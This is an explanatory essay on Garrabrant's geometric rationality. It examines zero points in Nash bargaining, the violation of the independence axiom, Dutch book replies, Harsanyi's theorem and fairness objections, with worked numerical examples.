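### Where the bargain starts

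The zero point matters even in a bargain over a single day. With powers of 2/3 and 1/3 and a zero point of no hours for either part, the parts settle on ten hours of work and five of play. If the gaming part were instead sure of three hours should the talks fail, the parts would divide only the remaining twelve hours two to one, and the person would work for eight hours and play for seven.

The baseline for the world-saving part can make a bigger difference. Garrabrant counts only the chance of saving the world that the person's own effort adds. Let $B$ be the chance that other people save it anyway, in units of what the person would add by working full time. If the baseline were certain doom instead, the bargain would maximise $(B+t)^{2/3}(1-t)^{1/3}$, where $t$ is the share of time spent working. The best choice would be $t = (2-B)/3$, or zero if $B$ is 2 or more. For example, someone whose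 full-time work would raise the chance from two percent to three percent has $B = 2$, so they would not work.

People who negotiate usually have a fallback if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that bargaining between moral theories is only a metaphor, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen without agreement. One has to choose a fallback, or zero point, that leads to sensible advice. The same is true of bargaining among the parts of Garrabrant's person.

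One candidate for the zero point is the worst result that each party could get from any available option, but then an option that nobody would choose can change the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who hands out grants and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans. Cash transfers to poor communities score 10 on both theories. A project against an infectious disease scores 15 on the first and 9 on the second, and leaflets promoting veganism score 20 and 0. If Abdullah has equal credence in both theories, the zero point is 10 and 0, and the bargain selects the disease project. If a fourth applicant then proposes to inject rats with many random chemicals, which scores −50 and 0, the first theory's zero point falls to −50 and the bargain switches to cash transfers. Abdullah can prevent this by considering only efficient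 options when he sets the zero point.

Another candidate for the zero point is the random dictator, a lottery that lets each party have its way with probability equal to its power. For the single day, this again gives the two-thirds split. The two zero points give different results when a good compromise is available. Garrabrant's example assumes that the person hasn't yet thought of starting a video game company to save the world. Suppose they have, and that working there full time would give each part 70 percent of what it could get from having the whole day to itself. With a zero point of nothing, the person spends all their time at the company. Under the random dictator, the world-saving part already expects 67 percent, so it gains little from the company and can hold out for more. The person then spends only 69 percent of the time at the company and the rest on ordinary world-saving,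 and the gaming part gets 48 percent instead of 70 percent.

A third possible starting point is doing nothing. This suits Garrabrant's example, where both parts get zero if the person neither works nor plays, but it would favour any party that was content with inaction.

An unlucky choice of zero point can even make the bargain follow a theory that the person hardly believes. Suppose one moral theory has 99 percent of the person's credence and another has 1 percent, and each gives 1 point to its own favourite option and 0 to the other's. Put the zero point at −100 for the probable theory and at 0 for the improbable one. The probable theory now gains 101 points if its favourite is chosen and 100 if the other's is. Since that difference is only about 1 percent, the bargain chooses the improbable theory's favourite. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt work out the general condition for this and say it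 is unclear how often real cases meet it.

Researchers ran into this problem when they used Nash bargaining to divide a charitable budget between worldviews. When each worldview could fall back on spending its own share of the money, the researchers found no good compromises, because every party preferred the fallback. Starting from a neutral zero instead produced compromises, but many parties would have preferred their own share.

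Garrabrant has no rule for choosing the zero point. In the opening post he thinks of it as an achievable default world, with everyone able to do at least that well, and he hopes that a better understanding of the boundaries between agents might help define it. In the last post he gives "Where do the zero points come from?" as an example of the flaws in the theory that he admits he has not been drawing attention to.

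## The break with expected utility theory

Given the parties, their powers and their zero points, weighted Nash bargaining ranks every option, including lotteries. An agent that follows this ranking will sometimes violate one of the axioms behind expected utility theory. Garrabrant accepts this and argues in the seventh post of the sequence that the axiom is wrong.

### Two definitions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that an agent can compare any two lotteries, that its comparisons are transitive, and that no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another (continuity). Their fourth assumption is the independence axiom. For any lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$ and any probability $p$ below 1,

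$$A \preceq B \iff pC+(1-p)A \;\preceq\; pC+(1-p)B,$$

where $\preceq$ means "is no better than". Mixing the same third lottery into two options never changes which one the agent prefers. An agent that satisfies all four axioms is VNM rational, which means that a single utility function $U$ exists such that

$$L \preceq M \iff \mathbb{E}_{O\sim L}[U(O)] \le \mathbb{E}_{O\sim M}[U(O)].$$

Garrabrant calls an agent geometrically rational if there is a probability distribution $P$ over utility functions, all with values in a fixed interval, such that

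$$L \preceq M \iff \mathbb{G}_{U\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{O\sim L}[U(O)] \;\le\; \mathbb{G}_{U\sim P}\,\mathbb{E}_{O\sim M}[U(O)].$$

Each utility function belongs to a part, and its probability under $P$ is that part's power. The agent first calculates each part's ordinary expected utility, then takes the geometric expectation across the parts. A VNM-rational agent with a bounded utility function is the special case where one part has all the power. Garrabrant doesn't think the definition is good enough to use outside that post.

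Suppose two parts have equal power. Outcome $A$ is worth 1 to the first part and 0 to the second, and outcome $B$ is the reverse. Either outcome scores $1^{1/2}\cdot 0^{1/2} = 0$. A fair coin flip between them gives each part an expected utility of 1/2, so it scores 1/2, and the agent prefers the flip to either outcome. A VNM-rational agent can't have this preference, because it values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same pattern to show that the bargaining rule violates independence. Independence requires that if $A$ and $B$ are equally good, they remain equally good after $A$ is mixed into both in the same proportion. But $A$ mixed with itself is still $A$, which scores lower than the coin flip we get by mixing $A$ equally with $B$.

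One reader asked Garrabrant why the definition needs two kinds of average. An agent that maximised the geometric expectation of a single utility function $U$ would also maximise the expected logarithm of $U$, as in Kelly betting. Its ordinary utility function would then be $\ln U$, and independence would hold. Independence fails in Garrabrant's definition because the agent takes the logarithm after averaging over outcomes.

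### Alice and Bob

Garrabrant's example is a married couple choosing where to live. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. If those were the only options, they would choose Boston because Bob's preference is stronger. Then Bob hears of a job in California that he would like far more than living in either city. They think he has an 80 percent chance of getting it, and they decide to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it.

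Garrabrant gives no utilities, so the numbers here are only an illustration. Alice and Bob have equal power.

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Bob | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.40 |

In a choice between only Boston and Atlanta, Boston is better, and no coin flip between them would improve on it. But Atlanta is the better fallback if there is an 80 percent chance of California. With Atlanta as the fallback, Alice's expected utility is $0.8\times0.4+0.2\times0.6 = 0.44$ and Bob's is $0.8\times1+0.2\times0.2 = 0.84$, so the product is 0.370. With Boston, they get 0.40 and 0.88, and the product is 0.352. The product is lower because switching to Boston raises Bob's expected utility by about 5 percent but lowers Alice's by about 9 percent. Atlanta becomes the better fallback once the chance of California exceeds one in four.

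The couple has violated independence, and the standard complaint is that someone could exploit them with a Dutch book, a series of trades that they accept but that is certain to leave them worse off. First they choose "California if possible, otherwise Atlanta" over "California if possible, otherwise Boston". Then the job falls through, and someone offers to switch them from Atlanta to Boston for a penny. They prefer Boston once California is out, so they pay, though they could have chosen the Boston policy for free.

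Garrabrant answers that the couple wouldn't pay. They are updateless, so they still count the worlds where Bob got the job, and in those worlds he did very well. Even if they had never discussed a fallback before the job fell through, they would go to Atlanta, because they would have agreed to that. One reader objected that in the only world that exists, Bob still wants to live in Boston. Garrabrant replied that he was talking about the couple's preferences, not Bob's.

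This is a case of an older dispute about dynamic choice. *On The Independence Axiom*, a later LessWrong post, sets out the economist Peter Hammond's 1988 result that an agent must satisfy independence if it always carries out its plans and its choices at every stage depend only on what is still possible. Hammond called the second condition consequentialism, in a technical sense. The couple keeps the first condition and gives up the second, a combination the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes a reply by the economist Mark Machina, who argued that consequentialism is essentially independence applied over time. If he is right, the Dutch book argument assumes what it is meant to prove.

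Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends independence as a requirement of rationality and argues in one chapter against resolute choice. LessWrong readers summarise his objection as a dilemma. When the time comes to carry out the plan, either the agent acts against its present preferences, or it has changed them to suit the plan and is no longer defending the ones it started with. Garrabrant would say that the couple's preferences never changed, since they were always about all the worlds together. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) partly supports him, arguing that if people value uncertain prospects in their own right, their behaviour over time can't show that they are irrational.

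The couple therefore escapes the Dutch book, as long as they stick to the plan. That doesn't yet give them a reason to have such preferences.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Several readers thought a theorem of Harsanyi's had already settled the matter. In *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* (1955), Harsanyi derived a weighted sum of individual utilities as the measure of a group's welfare. He built this theory on von Neumann and Morgenstern's (VNM), as Mongin and Pivato describe in *Social evaluation under risk and uncertainty* (2018). His theorem assumes that the group and each of its members are VNM rational, and that the group respects the Pareto principle, so it never goes against a unanimous preference and is indifferent whenever all its members are.

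The Pareto principle implies that the group's score for a lottery depends only on its members' expected utilities, so the score is some function $F(x_1,\dots,x_n)$ of them. Each member's expected utility and the group's score are both averages over the lottery's outcomes. The value of $F$ at an average of points must therefore equal the average of its values at those points, so $F$ is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities plus a constant.

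If Alice has weight $a$ and Bob has weight $b$, the sum favours Boston when $b > a$ and Atlanta when $a > b$. An 80 percent chance of California shrinks the difference between the cities to a fifth but can't reverse it. A couple that satisfied Harsanyi's assumptions would have the same fallback however likely California was.

One critic concluded that Garrabrant's rule might be a sensible procedure for groups, but that nobody should call its results "preferences" or its users "rational". Garrabrant asked why Bob can have preferences if the couple can't. This matters for the whole sequence because Garrabrant thinks Bob is also made up of parts with different wishes.

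Others read the theorem as an impossibility result, arguing that if a group must be VNM rational, it can't represent a voluntary agreement among its members. A commenter gave the example of two AIs, one of which wants at least 60 percent of the universe to be paperclips while the other wants at least 60 percent to be staples. They could avoid a war by merging into one AI that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. But the merged AI would pursue whichever goal had the higher weighted chance of success, so the AI with the other goal would refuse to merge. Another commenter suggested that they toss a coin they both trust and then build an AI with the winner's goal. The new AI would be VNM rational, but a VNM-rational group could not strictly prefer the coin toss to both of its possible results.

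Both sides accept the proof, so the theorem can't settle which of these readings is right. It does show that anyone who wants the couple to respect unanimous preferences and still choose Atlanta must give up the assumption that the couple itself is VNM rational.

### Compensation and richer outcomes

Another reader proposed that Bob insure Alice. They would go to Boston if the job fell through, and he would compensate her. If Boston is worth enough to him, both do better than under the Atlanta plan.

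*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, an essay that builds on Garrabrant's sequence, shows how much compensation can matter. Alice and Bob have 100 tokens to share. Alice can exchange a token for one cent, and Bob can exchange one for ten million dollars. If the zero point is no money for either, Nash's rule gives them 50 tokens each, worth 50 cents to her and 500 million dollars to him. If he can pay her, he should take all the tokens and give her half the money. Each then has 500 million dollars, which makes her far richer and leaves him no worse off. When payments are possible and both value money linearly, the rule amounts to maximising the total and sharing it equally. A commenter doubted that half was a fair share for Alice, who can get almost nothing for the tokens herself. The author replied that the deal needs her agreement as much as his.

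Garrabrant agrees that people who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximise the sum and compensate each other afterwards. He assumed that Alice and Bob couldn't, and said he had chosen a big decision so that compensation wouldn't obviously be possible. The assumption is more secure for the parts of a person who divides time between worlds, because the world-saving part can offer the gamer in world 5 only time, which is what they are bargaining over, and that gamer gets nothing from extra play in world 1.

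A third reader wanted to keep independence by describing the outcomes more fully. "Atlanta after losing the job offer" is a different outcome from "Atlanta when there was never an offer", so a single utility function for the couple could rank Atlanta above Boston in the first case and below it in the second. The reader thought this more natural than letting preferences depend on the agent's own beliefs.

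This works if the chance of getting the job is fixed. In the illustration, though, the better fallback changes when that chance passes one in four, so the outcome would have to be something like "Atlanta after losing an offer that was 80 percent likely". One can keep adding such details, but *On The Independence Axiom* points out that independence then fits any behaviour. It therefore can't show that Alice and Bob are irrational.

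### Fairness before and after the coin lands

The fairness objection to independence is much older than Garrabrant's sequence. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces it to the economist Peter Diamond in 1967, and notes that Amartya Sen developed it in 1970 and Harsanyi answered it in 1975. Machina (1989) also discusses it in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. In the usual version, a parent has one indivisible treat and two children, and would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. After the toss, a parent who considered only what was still possible would want to toss again.

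Fudenberg and Levine (2010) prove in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* that even a weak concern for fair chances conflicts with independence. In one of their examples, which resembles Alice and Bob's choice, someone may prefer getting 8 while another person gets 5 over both getting 7. But if a coin toss might instead give them 1,000 and the other person nothing, they may choose 7 each for the other outcome of the toss.

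They also identify a drawback of Garrabrant's rule, which is fair about chances but doesn't account for inequality in outcomes. For example, one coin flip might make two people both happy or both miserable, while another makes exactly one of them happy. Each person has an even chance of being happy under either flip, so the product of their expected utilities is the same. Many people would prefer the shared fate, but a rule that depends only on each person's expected utility must rank the two flips equally.

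Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a similar problem. A donor, James, is torn between a moral theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours animal welfare. On each theory, value rises linearly with the money spent on its cause. If the zero point is the worst available outcome according to each theory, James satisfies Nash's rule by dividing his budget in proportion to his credences. Many people want to split their donations this way, and maximising expected value wouldn't give them a reason to. But James satisfies the rule equally well by tossing a weighted coin and giving the whole budget to the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the coin. The rule's indifference between the two is one reason they tentatively prefer a form of expected value maximisation, though they don't count the rule's violation of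 independence as an objection in itself.

The same indifference would be awkward for the wish to play. With linear utilities and powers of 2/3 and 1/3, five hours of games every day score the same as a single die roll that gives the person a lifetime of games with probability 1/3 and a lifetime without them otherwise. Garrabrant's idea of local preferences can avoid this tie. Each result of the roll is a different possible world, so if the gamer in each world is a separate party, a roll that leaves one of them without games scores zero. But if each child's wish for the treat is local too, the same reasoning gives every option open to the parent a score of zero, including the coin toss, because some party gets nothing whatever the parent does.

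Gustafsson (2021) raises a more serious objection in *Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto*. Ex-ante prioritarianism transforms each person's expected well-being with a function that gives extra weight to the worse off, then adds up the results. If that function is the logarithm, this is Nash's rule with equal powers and the zero point set at zero well-being. His argument works for any function of the right shape, so one can check it with logarithms.

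A fair coin decides which of two choices somebody will face. After heads, they can give Alice and Bob 1 each, or give Alice 1.7 and Bob 0.5. After tails, the options are the same with the names exchanged. Since $1.7\times0.5 = 0.85$ is less than 1, someone who applies the rule after the toss will choose 1 each, whichever way the coin falls. But always choosing the unequal option would give Alice and Bob an expected 1.1 each, so choosing fairly after the toss lowers what both can expect before it.

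The argument therefore counts against the rule if people apply it afresh at each choice. It doesn't count against Garrabrant's updateless version, in which people compare whole plans before the toss and take the unequal option both times, since $1.1\times1.1$ is more than 1. Gustafsson considers this reply and objects that the point from which one evaluates plans is arbitrary. He also objects that after heads, the person must knowingly take from Bob, who will be worse off, to benefit Alice. This second objection should trouble a prioritarian more than Garrabrant, who wants fairness between whole prospects. But it would trouble Garrabrant too if Bob's wishes were local, because the Bob who loses after heads gains nothing from what would have happened after tails.

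### Whether the five worlds need the break

The reader who wanted richer outcomes also suggested that geometric rationality is appealing because people have roughly logarithmic preferences for most resources, which a single utility function can represent. One can test this on the split model, where the person plays for a fraction $1/i$ of the time in world $i$.

Maximizing a plain weighted sum gives the agent no reason to choose Garrabrant's policy. With the scales he used to solve the split model, the sum is the same for every policy. If a gamer's weight relative to $S$ is any different, the agent works all the time or plays all the time in that gamer's world.

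But suppose the person has diminishing returns from play, and their utility in world $i$ is

$$V_i(p) = ip+\ln(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of time they spend working. The slope is $i - 1/(1-p)$, which is zero when $1-p = 1/i$. So they play exactly as much in each world as in the split model. This person maximises expected utility and satisfies independence. They don't need parties, a bargain or updatelessness, since their choice in each world depends only on the leverage there. (A life with no play at all has a utility of minus infinity, which breaks continuity, but a tiny constant inside the logarithm repairs this and hardly changes the hours.)

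The two agree because $V_i$ is built from the bargain's own solution. The logarithm of the bargain's score is $\frac{2}{3}\ln S+\frac{1}{15}\sum_i\ln(1-p_i)$. Near the solution, where $S = 10$, one more unit of $S$ adds about 1/15 to this. Multiplying by 15 makes each unit of $S$ worth 1 relative to the sum of the $\ln(1-p_i)$, which is the exchange rate in $V_i$. The maximiser always uses that rate, while the bargainer's rate is $10/S$.

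The maximiser and the bargainer divide their time differently if an hour of effort achieves twice as much in every world. The maximiser then plays for a fraction $1/2i$ of the time. Doubling every leverage only changes the scale of $S$, so the bargainer divides its time as before. The table gives the hours of play in a fifteen-hour day.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 | World 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
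| Both, original leverage | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.75 | 3 |
| Maximiser, leverage doubled | 7.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Bargainer, leverage doubled | 15 | 7.5 | 5 | 3.75 | 3 |

A defender of expected utility can fairly say that Garrabrant's example gives no reason to abandon independence. Anyone who finds the working hours in it sensible can explain them by diminishing returns. The maximiser also copes better when the example includes an improbable sixth world of very high leverage. The bargainer in world 5 then stops working altogether, while the maximiser there still works twelve hours a day.

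Garrabrant can reply that $V_i$ contains an exchange rate between saving the world and playing games, and that he has no idea how to find one. The maximiser's playing time depends heavily on that rate. If the person cared a million times more about saving the world, the maximiser in world 5 would play for about a hundredth of a second a day, while the bargainer would still play for three hours. However, the bargainer would also play for three hours if each hour of work really did a million times more good in every world. Most people would think that gave them a strong reason to play less.
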